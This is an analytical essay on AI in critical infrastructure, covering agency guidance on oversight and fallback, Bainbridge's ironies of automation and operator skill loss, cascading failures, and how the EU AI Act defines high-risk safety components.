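The first principle is to understand AI. Owners should know its particular risks, agree with suppliers on who is responsible for what, and train staff to work without it. The agencies suggest teaching operators to check the AI's output against another instrument or their own senses, for example by feeling whether a machine is vibrating.

The second is to ask whether AI suits the job, since an established method may be enough. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants software to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, and beforehand it sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. The agencies also say owners should ask suppliers where their products contain AI, whether it needs an internet connection and how to disable it.

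The third principle covers governance and testing. Tests should begin on purpose-built equipment, where a crude setup is good enough to find early mistakes quickly. More realistic trials should follow, using real control hardware outside the working plant, before the AI enters the plant for further testing. ENEOS followed similar steps with its distillation column. The agencies also want owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to its non-AI controls. They acknowledge that international AI standards were written mostly for office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment.

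The fourth principle covers oversight and fallback. The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." If the AI only gives advice, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it acts directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices, so the agencies want owners to limit such control unless a person is in the loop. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, as Google's cooling system can, and emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

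The agencies also tell owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. In a hypothetical example, a company monitors 1,000 machines, of which 5 will fail within a month. The software flags all 5, but it also flags 2% of the healthy machines, or about 20. It has classified 98% of the machines correctly, yet four out of five alarms are false. Operators who notice this will start to ignore the alarms, including the real ones.

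"In the loop" is too blunt a term for some of these decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements:

- With people out of the loop, the AI acts within fixed safety limits and nobody approves or routinely watches its decisions.
- A person on the loop watches and can override it.
- A person in the loop has to approve each important action before it happens.
- People in command set the goals, limits and rules for escalation.

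They would use the first for stabilizing a grid within milliseconds, the second for steady operation, the third for restoring service and the fourth for crises. One plant may need all four or have to switch between them. This is more practical than a general preference for human approval, which would not work for a controller that acts as often as Google's.

### Risks that spread beyond the AI

Much of this advice assumes that the AI is a separate component that an owner can list in an inventory, disable and replace with the previous system. The risks that the agencies themselves list fit this assumption less well.

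Model drift is one example. A model becomes less accurate under conditions that its training data didn't cover, and a change to the production process can create those conditions. This can happen without anyone changing the AI, just as a digital twin can become inaccurate after someone replaces a pump. The agencies recommend updating models with new data from the plant, which helps, but each update also changes the model that passed the tests.

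The agencies also warn that AI usually makes the whole system more complex, and that tighter links between automated actions raise the risk of cascading failures. They write that adding AI to an existing network "inevitably generates new failure states for the overall critical infrastructure system", a claim that someone arguing for the environment view could also make. AI affects the fallback too, because switching it off doesn't undo the changes it has already made to the plant. For example, operators might have kept eight hours of water in a reservoir before the AI cut that to three to save energy. If the AI and the main pump then fail together, the crew can return to the old procedures at once, but they have three hours to repair the pump instead of eight.

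Operator dependence is the most awkward item on the list because it can slowly weaken manual control, one of the two fallbacks the agencies recommend. People who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses and forget how to run the equipment by hand.

### Bainbridge's ironies

This problem is much older than machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered process plants in which a computer handled normal operation and a person had to take over when something went wrong. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its operator may become. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can, so the operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, often with little support.

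Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots the target and makes the process swing around it. The difference is largely in the strength and timing of the operator's actions, and this skill fades without practice. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator who has spent enough years watching a screen may become inexperienced.

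In the earlier tank example, if the level starts 10 units off target, an operator who is out of practice and corrects by 1.9 times the error would move it to −9, then 8.1, then −7.3 units from target. The operator also has trouble telling whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections. Something has usually gone wrong before a manual takeover, so the job takes more skill than normal operation.

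An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The Iberian grid, for example, collapsed in about 90 seconds.

Monitoring is no easier. Experiments had shown that even motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if a company installs a computer because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can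 only judge whether they look acceptable.

Training is one of the two points on which Bainbridge's argument conflicts with the 2025 guidance. CISA and its partners say human oversight "maintains human training, which is critical in an emergency". Bainbridge would doubt that, because watching gives little practice in controlling, and an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly and gets no practice in working out what to do. Approving recommendations may keep an operator's attention on the plant, but it does not give the same practice as running it.

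The agencies also want AI to "fail gracefully", without disrupting critical operations, whereas Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks, the controller pumps harder and the pressure stays normal until the pump reaches its limit. A system can follow both pieces of advice if its service degrades gradually and it raises a clear alarm, but an owner who aims only for graceful failure might get a system that fails without alerting anyone.

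Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, practice on a simulator. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. She argued that a plant where failures would unfold within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that it should not be built without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her last irony was that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely have to step in. The guidance recommends that owners maintain people's competence but lets them decide how much practice to provide.

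Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of 1983 relied on people who had once run them by hand and whose successors would never learn those skills. The same could happen at ENEOS as its experienced staff retire.

### How good the recent evidence is

Laboratory research mostly supports Bainbridge. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a 2026 study of people supervising automation, mentions the "substitution myth", the mistaken idea that a machine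 can take over a person's task without changing anything else. The layer view in its simplest form is close to this idea.

Field evidence is much weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, experienced doctors working without it found growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. But only 19 doctors took part, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. The review's other supporting evidence is a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational results, while a large body of research on earlier technologies points the other way.

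None of this measures people who run industrial plants. *Sustaining Situational Assessment in Electrical Network Power Control* comes closer because it studies controllers of electricity transmission networks. It recommends regular formal training, jobs that include some nonroutine work, and regular checks of how well controllers can assess a situation. However, the controllers' work is only partly automated, and the study presents their work as a lesson for more automated workplaces. It doesn't show that AI has already made grid controllers worse at their jobs.

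The offshore industry has similar concerns. Grant's *Offshore energy industry urged to prioritise safety in the era of AI* reports that DNV, which sells safety assurance, presented research in 2025 arguing that unpredictable interactions between people and AI threaten operations more than cyberattacks or equipment failures. *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil, examines how drillers can keep an overview and intervene when a system makes its own decisions. Offshore magazine's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* reports that the regulator also issued a compliance order to the oil company Equinor after an audit that covered automated drilling, but such an order doesn't show whether the drillers had lost any skill.

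Skill loss is therefore a well-argued risk with good laboratory support, but nobody seems to have measured it properly in the control rooms where it would matter most. A company could learn a lot by timing a few planned manual takeovers each year. It should also plan for what happens after it removes an AI. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organizations tend to expect human ability to return by itself, even though skilled staff may have left and those who remain may have lost confidence in their judgment.

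### What AI does in control rooms in 2026

General accounts make AI sound well established in control rooms. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes utilities using it to balance loads and detect unusual behavior on the grid, and transport systems using it to coordinate traffic. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists uses from analytical dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. Neither account names an operator using AI in these ways. Verbs such as "optimize" and "coordinate" leave it unclear whether the software moves a switch itself or recommends that a person do so.

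The documented cases differ by sector:

- **Power:** Most specific examples are advice. Equipment makers now build in models that, for instance, predict how the grid's frequency will behave. Small models in local controllers can balance loads themselves, but that is far from giving AI the authority to switch transmission lines.
- **Water:** Hwaseong is the clearest case of authority to act, since its AI sets the valves and doses itself.
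- **Transport:** In a 2024 field deployment, reinforcement learning set variable speed limits, which drivers could still ignore. Robotaxis have more authority, but it is in the cars. Waymo's remote staff advise the AI, which reverses the usual arrangement.

AI seems most likely to have authority over a process when the process is fairly slow and has one owner, as at Hwaseong, the ENEOS column and Google's cooling plants. On a shared grid or road, AI more often advises or acts within a single device. These are only a handful of cases, and companies are more likely to publicize their successes. But the pattern makes sense, because a single owner can accept the risk without permission from anyone else on the network.

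If an operator accepts every recommendation within seconds, the AI is in effect making the decisions, even if the procedure manual describes it as advisory. A high acceptance rate may only mean that the advice is good, so a better test is whether operators reject bad recommendations. An owner could check this by inserting a few wrong recommendations in a simulator.

### Failures that spread between systems

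*SoK*, by Chandra Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, goes further than the 2025 guidance in treating risk as a property of connected systems. It analyzes recurring mechanisms by which AI changes what happens to infrastructure, rather than individual components or incidents. Its five mechanisms include the spread of failures from one system to another, the loss of effective human control, and the limits of an organization's ability to respond.

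Engineers already study how failures travel along wires and pipes. Thapa and colleagues add that failures can also spread through shared models, shared data and automated decisions that feed into one another. If two water companies in different countries share a model, a faulty update could make both add the wrong dose of chemicals on the same day, and a map of their pipes would not show the link. Automatic protective systems can also make a disturbance worse when they react to one another.

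There is little evidence for this, as Thapa and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the new connections as plausible, and only 23 of the 226 sources they reviewed addressed the spread of failures between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities. The best support may come from cases where AI wasn't in control. Data centers in Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same time partly because companies had copied the same designs, and protective disconnections in Spain triggered more disconnections. AI could add similar links, but we can't tell from these events how often it will.

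Thapa and colleagues' distinction between nominal and effective control is easier to apply. An operator has nominal control if the rules allow an override, and effective control if the override can work in time. They would measure the whole interval from the start of a problem to its containment. In a hypothetical case, software takes 5 seconds to detect a fault, the operator takes 60 to understand the alarm, a manager takes 120 to approve a response, and the equipment takes 30 to carry it out. The total of 215 seconds might be fast enough for a building's cooling but would be too slow for a grid collapse that lasts 90 seconds. Halving the detection time would save only 2.5 seconds.

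This adds a way to tell whether a fallback is quick enough, which the 2025 guidance lacks. It also supports the layer view when containment reliably takes less time than the harm needs to spread, because an owner then has good grounds for treating the AI as something people can bound.

### Dependence in both directions

On 3 December 2026, a year after the agencies published their guidance, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, released *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which argues that infrastructure increasingly depends on AI while AI depends on infrastructure. Data centers need electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply these are starting to use AI to run their own networks.

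This creates a circular dependency that a Purdue diagram of one plant can't show. If a utility's planning software runs in a distant data center, a power cut or a broken telecommunications link could make it unavailable just when staff need to restore the grid. Backup generators, local copies of the software, and practiced paper procedures would reduce the risk. San Francisco had a small version of this problem when the power cut that increased robotaxis' requests for help also hit the facilities they were supposed to return to.

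Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to become harder to reverse as it displaces workers, because fewer people will be able to intervene or go back to the old way of working. They want safeguards now, before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They cite the internet as a precedent, since utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have been exposed to cyberattacks ever since.

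A company could lose the ability to run a plant by hand without noticing. For example, a plant might have 20 people who can run it manually and need 12 to do so safely around the clock. If 10% of those remaining leave each year and their replacements only know the automated system, about 13 will be left after four years and fewer than 12 after five. The AI will work as well as before and the manual controls will still be there, but the company will no longer be able to switch to them for long without first hiring and training more people.

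The paper's forecast is stronger than the evidence on present use. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, while in the examples from power control it is still used mostly for advice. Reversal is also easy in some places, since ENEOS operators can return to conventional control whenever they like. But the argument holds even if AI is not yet essential, because if dependence grows through retirements and redesigned jobs, it will be hard to undo by the time it is well documented.

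The law can also be an obstacle to switching AI off. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that US authorities could not lawfully cut a data center's power quickly.

Thapa and colleagues recommend exercises in which staff run the system with some of its automation unavailable. For the plant in the example, running without the AI for one weekend a year would reveal the shortage of operators while some of the people who could train new ones were still there. The plant would lose some efficiency, and the company would have to choose a weekend when a mistake would do little harm.

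## The EU AI Act's definition of a safety component

The 2025 guidance is voluntary, so it could give every plant owner the same advice and leave each one to judge how much of it applied. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties backed by fines, so lawmakers had to decide which AI in a waterworks or power network those duties cover. They chose AI that acts as a "safety component". Whether an AI counts as one may depend on the removal question of whether the plant could run without it.

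### How AI in infrastructure becomes high-risk

The Act reserves many of its duties for "high-risk" systems. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, document the design, keep logs, build in human oversight and show that the system complies before they sell it. Under Article 6, the category covers AI in regulated products that need an independent safety assessment, such as lifts and gas appliances, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list is AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

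Under Article 3(14), an AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them, whatever its purpose. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the second criterion can cover systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety.

Recital 55, one of the numbered explanations before the Act's articles, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly. They directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function" (official wording, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX). The recital's examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm control in cloud computing centers.

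A fire alarm fits this description well, because a data center runs normally without one until there is a fire. But if the description is a strict condition, an AI that a plant can no longer run without would not be a safety component, however much harm its failure would do. The recital would then regulate the AI that best fits the layer view and exempt the AI that best fits the environment view.

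The phrase probably comes from machinery law. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive also defined a safety component partly as something the machine doesn't need in order to function. That left no gap, because the directive covered the necessary parts as parts of the machine. The AI Act regulates AI systems, not whole waterworks, so an AI system that a waterworks needs in order to function would usually escape the high-risk duties if it fell outside the definition.

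### Whether a necessary AI can still qualify

Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not bind them. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. Article 3(14) joins its two tests with "or", so meeting one is enough, and neither test depends on whether the plant needs the component. Under that wording, an AI that runs a power network is a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

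The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) define safety components more narrowly for infrastructure. They list six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop, and count an AI as a safety component "only if" it performs one of them. They exclude AI that only improves efficiency or lowers costs.

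In its chapter on regulated products, however, the European Commission applies both tests. An AI that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy qualifies as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Under the draft, then, the consequences of failure can make the optimizer in a boiler high-risk, but not the optimizer in a power network.

The Act seems to offer little basis for this difference, since both routes in Article 6 rely on the same definition. The best argument for the Commission is that Article 3(14) defines a component "of a product or of an AI system", and a power network is neither. A court would need help applying those words to infrastructure, and recital 55 is the obvious source. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) can't settle the matter because, according to their opening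 chapter, they are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The regulation did not change the other half of the definition, the dangerous-failure test.

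Lawmakers also added three paragraphs to Article 6, and the first two matter for infrastructure. Under the first, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimization, automation, convenience and similar purposes is not a safety component. Under the second, however, such AI "shall qualify" as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The exclusion applies to the whole Act, not just to regulated products, so the exception presumably does too. This strengthens the case that an AI can qualify as a safety component even if the system needs it to run. The Commission wrote its draft before these paragraphs became law, and its "only if" rule for infrastructure is now harder to defend. A court could still give recital 55 more weight, but the dangerous-failure test probably covers AI that the system needs to run.

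None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems, including those in infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards, on quality management.

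Systems already in service on 2 December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a model before the 2027 deadline, units of that model sold later are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A plant could therefore install an exempt controller in 2029 and keep the exemption even after laying off the operators who knew how to run the plant by hand.

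### Three systems under the definition

The two tests and the recital give different answers for a water-pressure monitor, an AI that dispatches power and a cooling optimizer.

| System | Safety-function test | Dangerous-failure test | Recital 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-pressure monitor | Included | Included if a missed warning could cause harm | Included as a named example |
| AI that dispatches power | Probably excluded | Probably included | Excluded if the network needs it |
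| Cooling optimizer | Excluded | Depends on the plant and its backups | Excluded because it saves energy and doesn't protect anything |

A water-pressure monitor is meant to warn of high pressure, which can burst a pipe, and low pressure, which can let dirty water in. Water still flows without the monitor. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, lists an AI pressure sensor as high-risk. If the water company later lets the same software set the pump speeds, the plant can't run without it. The recital then describes the software less well, even though its failure has become more dangerous.

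**AI that dispatches power** decides which power stations run and how much they produce. Its usual purpose is to meet demand cheaply, which is not a safety function, and a network can't run without some form of dispatch. But a bad schedule could overload lines or leave a region short of voltage control, as Spain was in April 2025. A long blackout endangers anyone who relies on a ventilator at home, so the dangerous-failure test should include this AI.

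The Commission might disagree. Its closest example is an AI that forecasts imbalances between electricity supply and demand. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it doesn't count the AI as a safety component because there is no "direct link" to harm. Yet it does count an AI that controls traffic lights, partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances. The difference may be that people and companies decide how to act on the forecast, while the traffic system changes the lights itself. An AI that dispatches power without waiting for approval is closer to the traffic system.

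A cooling optimizer like Google's exists to save energy. The Commission contrasts the gas-appliance AI with one that schedules a home's heating, whose failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. Google's optimizer resembles the heating scheduler as long as its local limits and backup rules work. Without them, a failure could overheat the servers. Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but the new exception in Article 6 mentions only health and safety, so an optimizer that could ruin servers without hurting anyone probably stays outside the definition. That could change if an emergency call center depended on those servers.

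Under the Commission's draft, classification also depends partly on whether a redundant system could prevent the harm. This is reasonable, since a working backup makes an AI less dangerous. But if an AI avoids the high-risk category because operators could take over by hand, the owner has no duty under the high-risk rules to keep those operators practiced, and the skills that justified the classification could fade.

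The draft adds that an AI system counts as high-risk only if a national government has formally designated its user as a critical entity. Two waterworks could run identical software and only one would have a high-risk system. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the combined conditions a "narrow gateway". Like the proposed 50 MW threshold for American data centers, the designation requirement could miss many small sites that fail in the same way on the same day.

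### Human oversight under Article 14

*Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output, and bring it to a stop in a safe state. Suppliers should also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. Adding a person doesn't exempt a supplier from these duties, because the European Commission holds that human involvement alone can't take an AI system out of the high-risk category.

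The distillation column at ENEOS would probably meet much of this standard, because operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control. The standard is harder to meet in a power network, where stopping the AI that dispatches power leaves the network in a safe state only if a working replacement takes over at once.

Ben Green's "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies call for. Green studied government decisions, not industrial plants, but his argument resembles Bainbridge's. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives a regulator some room to address this problem, for example by asking whether an overseer could act before the harm spreads.

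Article 14 is much less suited to effects that arise among several systems, because it assigns oversight one system at a time. Suppose each of the two overcorrecting controllers in the earlier example has a trained overseer and a stop button. The tank has swung from 10 to −14 to 19.6. If one overseer stops one controller, the other controller brings the level to −3.9 and then 0.8, which ends the problem. But each overseer sees a controller working as designed, so neither has a clear reason to press the button. If both press it, neither controller is running and the level stays at 19.6.

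The Commission's draft partly deals with this by treating several AI systems, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, as one when they form a larger system with a combined purpose. This would prevent a supplier from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking pieces. It would also help at a plant where one contractor joins several programs together, but not on a road or power network where competing companies' systems affect one another by accident, because those systems have no combined purpose.

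Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. Article 72 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, to analyze how they interact with other AI. These duties could reveal a conflict like the one between the two controllers, but if one controller is an efficiency tool outside the definition, its supplier doesn't have them. Neither article gives anyone authority over both controllers.

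### Narrow or broad

The first argument for a narrow definition is clarity. Lawmakers wrote in the Omnibus that the old definition "does not provide the necessary clarity" and risked making too many systems high-risk. A supplier knows what it designed a product to do but may know little about the plants that will use it. Under the dangerous-failure test, the supplier has to predict consequences that depend on each customer's pipes, backups and staff.

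The Omnibus describes complying with the Act as more burdensome than expected, though it gives no figures. A small water company might reasonably give up a tool that saves 5% on electricity if the paperwork costs more than the saving. Tools that play no part in a safety function would then go unused, with little gain in safety.

A narrow definition also encourages good engineering. Suppliers have a reason to build plants with independent limits and a working backup if those safeguards exempt the optimizer from the high-risk duties.

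But a test based on purpose gives the supplier a lot of control over the result, since the supplier describes the product's purpose. The test also fits the failures in Spain and Virginia poorly. The fixed power factor in Spain was an operating rule, and the counters in the Virginia data centers protected the owners' equipment. Neither was AI, but an AI doing the same job could harm the grid just as much, even if its purpose was not to protect the grid.

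The narrow approach has not provided much clarity so far either. The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI include a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions. On the same page, the Commission excludes a system that detects such anomalies so that an operator can check them. A supplier could easily describe the same product either way.

The broad reading would be easier to apply if the plant's owner helped classify the AI. The supplier could classify it by its purpose before sale, and the owner could then check what would happen in that plant if it failed. The owner would repeat the check after removing a backup, connecting the AI to new equipment or losing the staff who could run the plant without it. NERC already wants grid companies to do something similar when a data center grows or changes use.
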